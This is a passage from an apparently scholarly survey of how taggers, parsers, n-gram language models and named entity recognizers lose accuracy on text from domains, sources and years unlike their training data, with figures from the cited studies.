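Unknown words were the largest single cause of the tagger's errors on tweets. About 53 percent of the words it got wrong had never appeared in its training text, but the rest had appeared there.

Capital letters explain many errors of both sorts. In the WSJ, a capital inside a sentence is good evidence of a name, and taggers learn to rely on it. Twitter users often write names without capitals, put whole words in capitals for emphasis, or capitalize every word of a headline. The tagger labelled 59 proper nouns as common nouns and 54 common nouns as proper nouns. It also tagged "ARROGANT" as a proper noun. A longer word list would not help with such cases, because the tagger already knows the cue and its meaning has changed, as with the word "stock" in the anglers' handbook.

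Other errors come from constructions that are rare in news. Petrov and McDonald cite questions, commands, sentence fragments and long lists of names. They attribute the low scores on Yahoo! Answers to questions and commands in particular. The figures are consistent with that explanation, since the baseline parsed the reviews slightly better than the answers even though the reviews had more unknown words.

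Kummerfeld, Hall and colleagues (2012), in *Parser Showdown at the Wall Street Corral*, classified the mistakes parsers make. Counting wrong phrases is misleading because one mistake can make many phrases wrong. In "He was named chief executive officer of Applied in 1986", a parser attached "in 1986" to the company's name instead of to "named". That mistake produced four incorrect phrases and left out three correct ones. Their program repairs a wrong tree step by step, by moving, adding or deleting parts of it, and classifies each repair. Moving "in 1986" to its proper place corrects all seven errors, which the program counts as one group.

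They applied this to an improved version of Charniak's parser that had also been trained on its own analyses of unannotated news. It scored 92.1 on the WSJ, between 83.6 and 85.9 on eight genres of the Brown Corpus, 84.2 on blogs and 81.2 on email. A disproportionate share of the additional errors involved coordination (deciding what "and" or "or" joins) and the attachment of clauses. In "She intends to sell unless prices rise", for example, the last clause could attach to "intends" or to "sell". For both kinds of error, the worst of the eleven corpora had more than twice as many wrong phrases per word as the best. Both were especially common in humorous writing because it uses conjunctions in unusual ways, as in "She was a living doll and no mistake".

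Blogs and email caused problems that the Brown Corpus had not. The parser handled the internal structure of noun phrases about as well in Brown as in the WSJ, but much worse in blogs and email, largely because of web addresses and phone numbers. In email, it often failed on one-word phrases, many of them expressions of time. Kummerfeld and colleagues expected suitable training data to fix the errors on web addresses, but thought ungrammatical language and unconventional uses of words would be harder to deal with.

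### Whether accuracy collapsed

Foster and colleagues call their result a "drastic drop", and it is tempting to say that parsers collapsed outside the WSJ. The scores alone give one impression and the error rates another. In this table, the last column divides the share of errors on the new text by the share on the WSJ:

| System and new text | WSJ score | New score | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
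| Gildea's parser, Brown | 86.4 | 80.6 | 1.4 |
| Charniak's parser, Brown | 89.7 | 82.9 | 1.7 |
| Baseline parser, web | 88.2 | 77.1 | 1.9 |
| Charniak's parser, telephone conversations | 89.7 | 74.0 | 2.5 |
| Malt parser, tweets | 88.0 | 67.3 | 2.7 |
| Baseline parser's tags, web | 97.1 | 90.3 | 3.3 |
| Tagger, tweets | 96.3 | 84.1 | 4.3 |

Parsing accuracy fell on unfamiliar edited prose but did not collapse. A parser trained on the Wall Street Journal made roughly 50% more errors on the Brown Corpus than on Journal text, but it still got more than 80% of phrases right. Even on tweets, two thirds of the links between words were correct.

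Taggers kept the highest scores but had the largest relative increase in errors. If errors were independent, the tagger would tag every word correctly in about 66 percent of eleven-word sentences from the WSJ and 15 percent of those from tweets. That is accurate enough to estimate how often a certain verb appears in a million tweets, but the tagger is close to unusable when each tweet must be analyzed correctly.

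The most severe drop reported here was in German. Versley trained a statistical parser on newspaper text and measured its F1 score on the links between words in several kinds of text. It scored 79.7 on newspaper text, 78.5 on light fiction, 71.6 on serious literature and 54.2 on laws. Versley thought the low score on laws was probably because legal German often uses constructions that other written prose does not. Laws are carefully edited, so a parser's accuracy can fall sharply even on text without slang or spelling mistakes.

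### Harder text, different text and different annotation

A low score on a new corpus can have causes other than domain shift, such as text that is harder for any system. Comparing the score with that of a system trained on the target text tests for this. For the Brown Corpus, Ratnaparkhi's figures show that harder text can explain little of the lower score. The same comparison is not possible for the web or Twitter results, because nobody in those studies trained a parser on enough annotated text of the same kind. Sentence length does not explain those results, however, since sentences averaged 12 words in emails and 11 in tweets, about half the WSJ average, and short sentences are normally easier.

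Differences in annotation are a harder problem, because a parser trained on the WSJ learns its annotators' decisions along with the grammar of English. If the annotators of the second corpus decided differently, the scoring will count correct analyses as errors. Training on the second corpus would remove these errors too, so a higher score after that training could come from adapting to its annotation, its language, or both.

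The German parser in Versley's study was trained on one treebank and tested on sentences that followed another's guidelines. Versley wrote rules to convert between them, but even a perfect parser would have scored only about 89 after the conversion, because the guidelines differed on such matters as whether an adverb belongs to a noun or to the verb. The mismatch lowered scores on every kind of text, including the newspaper, so it does not explain the 25-point difference between newspaper and law.

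All the text in the 2012 shared task was annotated under the same guidelines, but the program that converted the annotated phrases into links between words had been built around the WSJ and made errors on web text. It recognized a list mainly by the word "and" or "or". Many lists on the web have neither, and the program marked their items as descriptions of one another. Petrov and McDonald called the result a "spurious domain shift". Parsers that learned links directly lost points for failing to reproduce these mistakes. Parsers that built phrases first did not, because the same program converted their output and introduced the same mistakes. *Graphs for SANCL-2012 web parsing results* estimated that, at equal WSJ accuracy, the phrase-building parsers scored 1.6 points higher on the web. Petrov and McDonald thought that these parsers might also be more robust because they take the overall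 shape of a sentence into account, but the scores do not separate that advantage from the effect of the conversion errors.

The WSJ guidelines don't cover hashtags or links, so Foster and colleagues chose to label them as proper nouns. They also replaced every user's name with the word "Username", and the tagger got 19 of its 43 occurrences wrong. These errors are partly a product of the experiment. One person corrected the whole treebank, and a second annotated a tenth of it. The two annotators agreed on 95.8 percent of the phrases, but not on whether "congrats" in "congrats Tiger!!" is an interjection or a noun. Disagreement on that scale might account for one or two points of a 20-point loss, but not for the rest.

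### Later parsers

Neural parsers later removed much of the loss on the Brown Corpus. In *Extending a Parser to Distant Domains*, Joshi, Peters and Hopkins (2018) trained a parser on the WSJ alone, and it scored above 90 F1 on Brown. Gildea's parser had scored 84.0 there after training on Brown itself. Joshi and colleagues credit better word representations, lists of numbers that a neural network learns for words from large amounts of unannotated text. A word that never occurs in the treebank can then have a representation similar to those of words that do.

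They claim this only for target text with grammar similar to the source's. On geometry problems, the parser at first analysed only 45 percent of the sentences without error. About sixty partly annotated examples raised that to 73 percent. Better knowledge of words evidently helped less with unfamiliar constructions, but a small amount of the right training text helped a lot, as it had in Sekine's experiments.

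Parser accuracy still varied by domain in 2025. *Contrastive Learning on LLM Back Generation Treebank for Cross-domain Constituency Parsing* (2025) tests parsers on five kinds of text and reports that general language models such as ChatGPT and Llama-3 mostly produced faulty trees or none. One of its specialized parsers had an F1 of 92.3 on law, 87.5 on forum posts, 86.6 on literature, 86.5 on dialogue and 84.0 on reviews. Versley's German parser, by contrast, did by far the worst on law.

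## Language models measured on text from other sources

An n-gram language model, unlike a parser, needs only plain text for training and testing, so researchers could measure domain shift even between similar sources, such as two news agencies or the same newspaper in two different years.

### Rare word sequences

N-gram counts depend on their source partly because most three-word sequences are rare. *Adaptive Statistical Language Modeling* (Rosenfeld, 1994) reports that, after training on 38 million words of the Wall Street Journal, about a third of the trigrams in new articles were missing from the training text when the vocabulary was 20,000 words. The share fell to 21 percent with a vocabulary of 5,000. The vast majority of trigrams in the training text occurred only once, so much of the model depends on what the newspaper happened to be covering.

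In one common form of smoothing, backing off, the model uses the trigram count if there is one and otherwise falls back on the word pair:

P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = (1 − d) × Count(w₁ w₂ w₃) / Count(w₁ w₂), if the trigram occurred in training

P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = α × P(w₃ | w₂), if it did not

The discount d takes a little probability from the trigrams that occurred, and α distributes it among the rest so that the probabilities still add up to 1. For "net the trout" in the anglers' handbook, a model trained on financial news would probably fall back on the probability of "trout" after "the", or on the frequency of "trout" alone.

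Backing off to a word's overall frequency can overestimate the probability of an unseen word pair. Goodman (2000), in *Putting It All Together*, gives the example of "Francisco", a fairly common word that almost always follows "San". A model that backs off to its overall frequency will give "eggplant Francisco" too high a probability. Kneser-Ney smoothing avoids this by counting how many different words "Francisco" has followed, instead of how often it occurs. Both methods compensate for having too little training text, but they assume that it is the same kind of text the model will be used on.

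### Two news sources

Rosenfeld trained a trigram model on 38 million words of Wall Street Journal articles from 1987 to 1989, then tested it on other Journal articles and on Associated Press stories from the same period.

| | Wall Street Journal | Associated Press |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-vocabulary words | 2.2% | 3.9% |
| Trigrams that occurred at least twice in training | 60% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 105 | 206 |

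Most readers would consider these two sources very similar, yet the perplexity doubled. That is a cost of one extra bit per word.

Perplexity depends on the text as well as the model, but AP stories were probably no harder to predict than Journal text. In the same thesis, a model trained on 5 million words of the Journal had a perplexity of 173 on Journal text, and one trained on 5 million words of AP stories had a perplexity of 170 on AP text. The difference in unknown words makes this comparison approximate. Five million words of AP text also produced a better model of AP stories than 38 million words of the Journal did.

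The mismatch between news and conversation is much worse. In a later survey, Rosenfeld reports that 2 million words of transcribed telephone calls are far better for modelling casual telephone talk than 140 million words of television and radio news transcripts. Broadcast news is also spoken, so the gap can't come only from the difference between speech and writing.

### Common phrases that disappear

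Durrett and Klein (2011), in *An Empirical Investigation of Discounting in Cross-Domain Language Models*, tested whether phrases that occur often in one newspaper also occur often in another, so that only the counts of rare sequences are unreliable. They used pairs of corpora of 50 million words each. For every trigram, they subtracted its count in the second corpus from its count in the first. They called the difference the empirical discount because it is the amount by which a model should reduce the first count.

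They first divided the New York Times articles of 1995 randomly into two halves. Trigrams that occurred 10 times in one half occurred 8.5 times on average in the other, a discount of 1.5. The discount was about the same for more frequent trigrams, as Kneser-Ney smoothing assumes. But when the second corpus came from another year of the same newspaper, the discount grew with the count, and it grew faster when the second corpus came from the French news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP). Trigrams with a count of 10 in the Times occurred 6 times on average in AFP stories of the same year, but almost 40 percent of them never occurred there and a few were very frequent.

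Durrett and Klein then built a model whose discount grows with the trigram's count. For one model trained on AFP stories and adjusted on Times text, the best discount for a trigram with count i was 1.31 + 0.27i. A trigram seen 10 times therefore counts as about 6, and one seen 100 times as about 72. This lowers the weight of phrases from the source text but can't add phrases from the target text. On Times articles from 2004, this kind of discount lowered an AFP-trained model's perplexity from 273 to 259. A model trained on the Times itself had a perplexity of 152, so better discounting recovered only about an eighth of the loss.

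Their results also suggest that tests on familiar text can favour the wrong method. With models trained on the Times, an improved version of Kneser-Ney smoothing clearly beat an older method that mixes trigram, word-pair and single-word estimates (152 against 165). With AFP training text, the two methods scored almost the same (273 and 274).

A language model's performance on new text is predictable when that text comes from the same source as its training text. Chen (2008), in *Performance Prediction for Exponential Language Models*, built more than 200 n-gram models and shuffled the sentences so that training and test text came from the same source. A simple formula based on a model's fit to its training text and the size of its parameters predicted bits per word on the test text with a correlation of 0.9996. The formula uses no information about the test text, so it can't predict how performance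 will change when the source changes.

### Mixing two models

Developers often have a small amount of target text and a large amount from elsewhere. Linear interpolation trains a model on each and takes a weighted average of their predictions:

P(w | h) = λ × P_target(w | h) + (1 − λ) × P_source(w | h)

Here h is the history (the words before w), and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. A program chooses the λ that gives the lowest perplexity on target text held out of training. Rosenfeld found that a few thousand words per weight, or fewer, were enough for this. Interpolation is also safe, because if the source model is useless, λ will come out close to 1 and the mixture will do about as well as the target model alone.

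Its weakness is that the same λ applies to every word. A news model may predict politicians' names well and the way people answer the telephone badly, but it gets the same weight in both cases. For telephone conversations, adding 40 million words of the Journal, or even 140 million words of broadcast transcripts, improved performance by only a few percentage points over a model trained on 2.5 million words of conversation. By one estimate, adding 30 million words from other sources would have helped less than adding another million words of conversation.

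Rosenfeld concluded that the adaptation methods were too crude. It may also be that news text does little to help a model predict conversation, however the two are combined. The figures are compatible with both explanations.

### The cache

Interpolation needs target text in advance. A cache model instead collects it during use, relying on the tendency of writers and speakers to repeat themselves. The program keeps a list of recent words, computes their frequencies and mixes these with the fixed, or static, model:

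P(w | h) = λ × P_static(w | h) + (1 − λ) × P_cache(w | h)

Suppose that a recognizer trained on financial news is transcribing a talk about fishing. The static model gives "trout" a probability of 0.0001. The word makes up 2 of the last 200 words, so the cache gives it 0.01. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the result is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00009 + 0.001 = 0.00109

which is about eleven times the static probability. A word that is not in the cache loses a tenth of its probability. In bits, "trout" gains 3.4 and each absent word loses 0.15, so the cache lowers perplexity as long as more than about one word in 24 gains as much as "trout" does.

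The model in Kuhn's *A Cache-Based Natural Language Model for Speech Recognition* (1988) kept a separate cache of up to 200 words for each part of speech. On the LOB corpus of British English, perplexity fell from 332 to 107. The best weights did not show the cache helping mainly with nouns, verbs and other content words, as Kuhn had expected it would. Kuhn and de Mori published the method in *A cache-based natural language model for speech recognition* (1990), followed by *Corrections to "A Cache-Based Language Model for Speech Recognition"* (1992).

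Later gains were much smaller, and the size of the training text is one likely reason. Kuhn had trained on fewer than 400,000 words. In Goodman's experiments on Journal text, adding a cache to a trigram model reduced perplexity by 37 percent when the training text had 100,000 words, but by only 15 percent when it had 290 million. A well-trained model already predicts much of what the cache would add. The static model is worse on text from another source, which is consistent with Rosenfeld's finding that caches were more useful on AP stories than on the Journal.

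Jelinek, Merialdo and colleagues, in *A Dynamic Language Model for Speech Recognition*, added a cache to IBM's dictation system, which had a vocabulary of 20,000 words. Five speakers dictated 14 memos and messages. The cache reduced errors by 5 or 6 percent in the first 300 words of a document, by 24 percent after the first 500, and by 10 percent on average. The test covered only about 5,000 words, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern is to be expected, because a cache can do little at the start of a document, when the recognizer has the least information about it. A cache also can't help with the first occurrence of a word or with words outside the vocabulary.

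In this experiment the cache contained the correct text, as it would if the speaker fixed every mistake. If the recognizer prints "trout" as "trot" and the mistake is left in the cache, "trot" becomes more likely the next time. Goodman filled a cache with the recognizer's own output and got no reduction in errors, and performance got worse when the weights came from correct text.

### Triggers and topics

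A cache raises the probability of "trout" only after someone has said "trout", but "fishing" and "river" are also clues. Rosenfeld called words A and B a trigger pair if the occurrence of A earlier in the document changes the probability of B. People use these clues when they guess the next word of a document. In an informal experiment at IBM, the next word or a related one had already occurred in 40 percent of the cases where people guessed better than a trigram model.

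There are far too many possible pairs to use them all, so Rosenfeld ranked them by mutual information, the average number of bits that one event reveals about another:

I(A, B) = Σ P(a, b) × log₂(P(b | a) / P(b))

The sum covers four cases, because A either has or hasn't occurred earlier (a) and the next word either is or isn't B (b). "Brest" is a much stronger clue to "Litovsk" than "stock" is to "bond", but "stock" and "bond" are the more useful pair because "Brest" is so rare. The best trigger for more than two thirds of words was the word itself, so a simple cache captures much of the benefit.

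Interpolating the triggers with a trigram model reduced perplexity by just 10 percent. Rosenfeld got more out of them with a maximum entropy model, which gives each clue its own weight:

P(w | h) = exp(Σ λᵢ fᵢ(h, w)) / Z(h)

Each feature fᵢ is 1 if a certain condition holds, such as that "stock" occurred earlier and w is "bond", and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights λᵢ until the model predicts each feature as often as it occurs in the training text, and Z(h) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Combined with a trigram model and caches, this model reduced perplexity on the Journal from 105 to 71. It reduced perplexity on AP stories from 206 to 130, with all the training text still from the Journal.

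That is an impressive improvement, but it hardly reduced the effect of the domain shift. Perplexity on AP text was 1.96 times as high as on the Journal before adaptation and 1.83 times as high after. Triggers also come from the training text, so they may go out of date. Rosenfeld notes that "ceasefire" might be a good trigger for "Iraq" in news from 1991 and for "Sarajevo" two years later.

Topic models group whole documents or sentences instead of linking pairs of words. In the sentence mixture model of Rukmini Iyer and Mari Ostendorf, which Goodman describes, a program first sorts the training sentences into a few types, typically four to eight. It then trains a trigram model on each type and mixes it with a model of the whole corpus, since each type has less text to learn from. The probability of a sentence is a weighted sum over the types:

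P(w₁ ... wₙ) = Σⱼ σⱼ × Πᵢ P(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₂, wᵢ₋₁, type j)

The weights σⱼ add up to 1. The model multiplies the word probabilities within each type before adding the types together, so the type that fits the whole sentence best contributes most of the total. The model therefore can't easily use the financial news type for half of a sentence and the sport type for the other half.

Goodman found that sentence mixtures reduced perplexity on the Journal by 7 to 9 percent, and by more when there was more training text. Clarkson and Robinson divided their training text by topic, trained a model on each topic, and weighted the models to suit the text being recognized. This reduced perplexity by 24 percent on test text from several domains, compared with 14 percent for a cache that gave less weight to older words.

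Jerome Bellegarda's 2004 survey of language model adaptation covers a wider range of methods, which Durrett and Klein summarize as ranging from mixtures of counts or probabilities to explicit models of syntax and meaning. One method that uses meaning, latent semantic analysis, compresses a table of which words occur in which documents into 100 to 150 dimensions, then places each new document in that space to estimate its mixture of topics. Topic methods suit a varied corpus that already contains text similar to the target, but no grouping of newspaper articles will resemble telephone conversation.

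### From perplexity to recognition errors

Most of these gains are reductions in perplexity, and people who use a speech recognizer care about its errors. Some studies measured both. Besides Rosenfeld and Goodman, they include Chelba, Schalkwyk and colleagues, in *Query Language Modeling for Voice Search*, who compared small and large models of the queries people type into Google. All the figures below are relative reductions:

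| Change to the language model | Perplexity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers and caches, Journal text (Rosenfeld) | 32% | 10–14% |
| Triggers and caches, AP text (Rosenfeld) | 37% | 10% |
| Several techniques combined, Journal text (Goodman) | 41% | 8% |
| Larger model of search queries (Chelba and colleagues) | 41% | 10% |

Goodman measured perplexity with a cache and word error rate without one. The word error rate fell by less than one percentage point, from 9.7 to 8.9 percent.

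One reason for the difference is that a recognizer only has to rank the right sentence above alternatives that sound similar. In the "writer" and "rider" example, sound and language model together favoured "writer" by 25 to 1. A better language model might raise that to 50 to 1 and save a full bit on the word, but the transcript would be the same. Every such improvement lowers perplexity, but it reduces errors only where the wrong word had been ranked first.

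*A maximum entropy approach to adaptive statistical language modelling* (Rosenfeld, 1996) notes that perplexity measures only the probability a model gives to real sentences. A model may give a few nonsensical sentences far too much probability with almost no effect on perplexity, and the recognizer may then choose one of them. Goodman's models only reordered the recognizer's 100 best guesses for each utterance, so even perfect choices would have left 5.2 percent of the words wrong.

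Rosenfeld mentions a rule of thumb that the error rate is proportional to the square root of perplexity. By this rule, a 32 percent reduction in perplexity should cut errors by 18 percent, since the square root of 0.68 is 0.82. Errors fell by 14 percent at best. For the other three rows, the rule predicts reductions of 21 to 23 percent, which is at least about twice the measured reductions.

Rosenfeld's unadapted recognizer had a word error rate of 19.9 percent on Journal text and 22.1 percent on AP text, although perplexity was twice as high on the AP text. The speakers were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that perplexity overstates how much a new source harms recognition. Telephone calls also cause problems for the acoustic model.

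### Whether more text would help

Rosenfeld's results give some support to the idea that more training text could solve the problem of domain shift. On Wall Street Journal text, the perplexity of a trigram model fell from 269 with 1 million words of training text to 173 with 5 million and 105 with 38 million.

In the 2000 survey, however, Rosenfeld thought this progress was ending. According to an informal estimate from IBM, models based on word pairs stop improving after several hundred million words, and trigram models after a few billion. Some domains already had that much text. But the estimate applies to sequences of a fixed length, and more text makes longer sequences useful. Goodman found that with ordinary smoothing, replacing trigrams with five-word sequences raised perplexity by about 6 percent with 100,000 words of training text but lowered it by 15 percent with 290 million. Sequences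 longer than five words gave almost no further improvement.

Chelba and colleagues trained on 230 billion words of American search queries, about 6,000 times as much text as Rosenfeld had. This text contained 97 percent of the trigrams in new queries, so rare trigrams were almost no longer a problem for queries. Newspaper text would need more data to reach the same coverage, because queries are short and repetitive.

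Dependence on the source had not. Chelba and colleagues trained separate models on American, British and Australian queries and tested each on all three, with these perplexities:

| Training queries | American test | British test | Australian test |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 132 | 234 | 251 |
| British | 260 | 110 | 224 |
| Australian | 276 | 210 | 124 |

There were about four times as many American queries as British ones, and four times as many British as Australian. The American model therefore had about sixteen times as much training text as the Australian model, but its perplexity on Australian queries was twice as high. After the researchers had cut the models down to a practical size, a model trained on all the queries pooled together also did worse on Australian queries than the Australian model, with a perplexity of 271 against 171. About three quarters of the pooled text was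 American, so a weighted mixture would have been a fairer test.

The age of the training text may matter too. When Chelba and colleagues added a much larger set of older queries to the most recent 230 billion words of queries, perplexity rose from 121 to 132. They were cautious about this result because the vocabulary had also changed and a trigram model may be too simple to benefit from so much text. The difference disappeared once they reduced the models to a practical size.

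More data would solve the problem of rare sequences, but it would solve domain shift only if it resembled the target text. Rosenfeld's estimate that trigram models were close to saturation therefore matters less than it may seem, because even a saturated model would have learned the frequencies of its source. For telephone conversation, suitable text was also more expensive than news text because the calls had to be recorded and transcribed.

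## Name recognition tested across genres and years

Different sources mention different people and places, and the names in the news change from year to year. Named entity recognition is the task of marking the people, places and organizations in a text, and most of its training text was news. One standard collection, MUC-6, consists of Wall Street Journal articles, and another, CoNLL-2003, consists of Reuters stories from 1996 and 1997. *Design Challenges and Misconceptions in Named Entity Recognition* (Ratinov and Roth, 2009) reported an F1 of 90.8 on the Reuters test set, the best result at the time.

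### Capital letters, neighbouring words and name lists

Bikel, Schwartz and Weischedel, in *An Algorithm that Learns What's in a Name*, built a recognizer from a hidden Markov model. It works much like a tagger, but its hidden states are the types of name, plus one for "not a name". To mark "Jones" as a person in "Mr. Jones eats", it multiplies several probabilities, including these two:

P(person | not a name, "Mr.") × P("Jones" | person, not a name)

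To judge whether "Jones" in "Mr. Jones" is a person's name, the program multiplies two probabilities. The first is the chance that a person's name follows "Mr.", which is high. The second is the chance that a person's name begins with "Jones" when the word before it was not part of a name. The program also gives each word one of 14 features, such as "starts with a capital", so the capital letter in "Jones" counts as evidence even if the word never occurred in training. Many recognizers also look words up in lists of first names, cities and companies.

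All three cues can fail outside ordinary news prose. The table below applies them to a line in capitals from a 2020 news article, the tweet "i heart beltran", and part of a sentence that Bikel and colleagues converted to speech recognizer output format.

| Text | Capital letters | Neighbouring words | Name lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBASSADOR TO THE UNITED NATIONS: LINDA THOMAS-GREENFIELD | Every word has them | A colon, not a title, comes just before the person's name | An old list may have "Linda" but not the surname |
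| i heart beltran | There are none | "heart" is a verb here, but rarely in news | The list must include this player and ignore capitals |
| SIMON KESWICK THE HEAD OF HONGKONG LAND HOLDINGS LIMITED | Every word has them | The comma after "Keswick" is missing, and "Ltd." has become an ordinary word | "Hongkong" doesn't match "Hong Kong", and a match would suggest a place |

Even in ordinary prose, the cues a name recognizer uses depend on its training text. Bikel and colleagues' recognizer marked the Turkish company "Birgen Air" as a place. The word "Birgen" was not in the training text, "Air" appeared there mainly in place names such as "Edwards Air Force Base", and only a comma preceded the company's name.

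Missing capitals matter much less if the training text lacks them too. Bikel and colleagues' recognizer had an F1 of 94.9 on Wall Street Journal articles. When they converted the training and test text to capitals and retrained it, it scored 93.6. They then imitated speech transcripts by also removing the punctuation and spelling out the numbers, and it scored 90.7, though this text contained no misrecognized words. The best systems with hand-written rules scored 96.4, 89 and 74 on the three versions. The rules that scored 74 had not been prepared for speech, and Bikel and colleagues estimated that another month's work would have added about 10 points.

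In *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition*, Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva (2017) trained two recognizers on ordinary newswire and tested them on a collection of broadcast news with all its names in lower case. Both had an F1 of zero. One of them, Stanford NER, reached 41.6 after training on text from the same collection.

### From newspapers to e-mail and company filings

Kosseim and Poibeau (2001), in *Extraction de noms propres à partir de textes variés*, tested hand-written systems built for newspapers on two kinds of informal English: transcripts of search-and-rescue telephone calls and e-mails about telecommunications. Three systems that scored between 0.69 and 0.86 on MUC-6 scored between 0.41 and 0.57 on the calls. A fourth fell from 0.90 to 0.50 on the e-mails. Human annotators scored 0.97 on the calls and 0.90 on the e-mails, so people could still identify most of the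 names. The scores on the calls are rough because the transcripts contained only about 2,200 words, while the e-mails contained about 50,000.

The systems missed names mostly because the names varied in form. News writers put "Mr" before a surname and "inc." after a company name, but people writing to colleagues seldom do. On the telephone, speakers shortened the Transportation Safety Board to "Transportation Safety", dropping the word that identifies it as an organization. These failures came from brittle rules, since the systems had not learned from data, but a recognizer that learns the same cues from newspapers should have the same weakness.

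Vilain, Su and Lubar (2007), in *Entity Extraction is a Boring Solved Problem*, found large losses even on text that looks similar to the training material. They tested two statistical recognizers trained on MUC-6 and three hand-written ones. These are the F1 scores of the two statistical systems and of the hand-written system that did best on general news:

| Test text | Statistical (HMM) | Statistical (CRF) | Hand-written |
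|---|---|---|---|
| General news | 74.5 | 84.9 | 94.3 |
| Business news on the web | 69.1 | 69.2 | 80.1 |
| Companies' annual filings | 42.7 | 52.6 | 61.1 |

CRF stands for conditional random field, a model that scores whole sequences of labels, as an HMM does, but can combine many overlapping cues.

Organizations made up 29 percent of the names in the general news but 65 percent in the business news and 70 percent in the filings, and their names are usually harder to recognize than those of people or places. Newspapers shorten "3M Corporation" to "3M", whereas filings use "the Corporation". Business sites often left out "inc." Vilain and colleagues traced the rules of their hand-written system and found that a missing label such as "inc." contributed to 81 percent of its failures to find organizations. Informality can't explain the low scores on the filings, which are formal documents like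 the German laws that Versley's parser handled badly.

### Nineteen test sets

Augenstein and colleagues compared three learned recognizers on 19 test sets. Two, CRFSuite and Stanford NER, use CRFs. The third, SENNA, is an early neural system that uses word representations learned from unannotated text. They trained each system on text from the same corpus as the test set, then repeated the tests with systems trained on the newswire part of a large corpus called OntoNotes, which contained 33,676 names. Stanford NER scored 82.8 on other newswire from OntoNotes. Its F1 scores on a selection of the other sets were:

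| Test text | Names in its own training text | Trained on its own text | Trained on OntoNotes newswire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news (CoNLL-2003) | 20,061 | 87.1 | 53.5 |
| Broadcast news | 8,316 | 85.8 | 47.9 |
| Broadcast conversation | 5,526 | 72.5 | 69.4 |
| Weblogs | 3,850 | 60.5 | 62.2 |
| Telephone conversations | 856 | 54.1 | 62.5 |
| Tweets (MSM 2013) | 2,815 | 70.3 | 38.9 |
| Tweets (Ritter) | 816 | 48.6 | 31.2 |

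The last row uses a set of tweets that Alan Ritter and others published in 2011. The row's final figure is calculated from the precision and recall that Augenstein and colleagues report.

Newswire was a poor substitute for tweets as training data, but systems trained on it recognized names in telephone conversations better than systems trained on telephone conversations did. The newswire contained about 40 times as many names, which evidently outweighed the difference in genre. The amount of training text also partly explains the low scores on Twitter. When Augenstein and colleagues cut every training set to the same number of names as the smallest, Stanford NER scored 51.3 and 42.7 on the two sets of tweets in the table and 41.3 on OntoNotes newswire.

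One of the largest losses, 34 points, was between Reuters and OntoNotes, even though both are collections of news. They differ in their sources and dates, and their annotators followed different guidelines. OntoNotes, for example, has a separate class for nationalities and for religious and political groups, which overlaps with organizations. The loss therefore can't measure the effect of any one of these differences.

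The word representations in SENNA, an early neural recognizer, helped most when there was little training text. With the reduced training sets, its average F1 was 49.0, against 44.1 for Stanford NER, a CRF. With the full sets it was only slightly ahead, and when both were trained on newswire, it was slightly behind (40.5 against 41.5). SENNA was therefore not much more robust to domain shift than a good CRF.

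### Names seen in training and new names

Augenstein and colleagues also divided the names in each test set into those that occurred in the training text and those that did not. When Stanford NER had trained on text from the same corpus, its F1 averaged 84 on the seen names and 48 on the unseen ones, mostly because it missed more of the latter. In the Reuters test set, half the names were unseen. In Ritter's tweets, three quarters were, and the recognizer found far fewer of them:

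| Test text | Share of names unseen | Recall on seen names | Recall on unseen names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 50% | 94% | 79% |
| Tweets (Ritter) | 75% | 80% | 20% |

Weighting these figures by the shares of seen and unseen names gives an overall recall of about 87 percent on Reuters and 35 percent on the tweets. If the tweets had contained the same share of familiar names as Reuters, with recall on each group unchanged, their overall recall would have been 50 percent. If Reuters had contained the same share of new names as the tweets, its overall recall would have been 83 percent. The larger share of new names in the tweets therefore accounts for between 4 and 15 points of the 52-point gap. Most of the gap arises because the recognizer could find a new name in Reuters from its form and context but usually could not in a tweet. But the tweets supplied only 816 training names, so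 the recognizer also had less chance to learn those cues.

A recognizer can also do poorly on names that occurred in its training text. When Stanford NER was trained on newswire, its average F1 on seen names fell to 54, while its average on unseen names stayed about the same, at 51. On Reuters it did worse on seen names (54) than on unseen ones (63). Augenstein and colleagues suspect that training on other text encourages better generalization, and they note that Reuters has many cricket reports, in which unfamiliar names occur in very regular contexts. Differences in annotation are another possible reason, since a recognizer that has memorized one label for a name will lose points wherever the new guidelines require another.

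A program that only memorizes names still gave a good indication of how the learned recognizers would rank on different corpora. Such a program runs quickly, so it can help someone choose among several training sets, although it needs some annotated target text.

### Keeping the source fixed while time passes

Genres differ in their writers, topics, style and often annotation rules all at once. Tests across years can avoid much of this by using articles from the same newspaper, annotated by the same rules, so that only the date varies. In *Is this NE tagger getting old?*, Mota and Grishman (2008) drew one sample from each year of an eight-year corpus. They compared the samples' language and names, then trained and tested a name recognizer on them. The recognizer's F1 correlated with how similar the samples were and how many names they shared. They concluded that name recognizers may quickly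 become obsolete.

Testing across several years also helps to distinguish ageing from the effect of one unusual year. If a recognizer ages, its score should fall as the gap between training and test years grows, whichever comes first. If a war or an election dominated one year's news, scores should drop for that year whether the training text is one year away or six. A single comparison between an old sample and a new one can't separate these cases. Even a steady decline may come from gradual changes in topic, and testing for that would require comparing articles on the same subject, such as cricket reports, from different years.

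Drift on Twitter appears to be faster but is harder to measure. In *Crowdsourcing and annotating NER for Twitter #drift*, Fromreide, Hovy and Søgaard (2014) annotated 1,467 tweets and corrected the annotation of another 2,975. They found that existing recognizers, even those with good reported scores on tweets like their training data, often did badly on new samples of tweets, and attributed this to significant language drift. However, Fromreide and Søgaard (2014) note in a related paper that their tweets were sampled differently from those used to train Ritter's system, so its low score on their data may reflect how the tweets were selected as well as when they were posted.

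Augenstein and colleagues measured what share of the names in one corpus also occur in another. Pairs of Twitter collections shared between 3 and 16 percent, while OntoNotes newswire contained between 35 and 57 percent of the names in three other news collections. The Twitter collections were much smaller, which would lower the overlap even if names changed no faster on Twitter than in news.

### Reuters in 1996 and 2020

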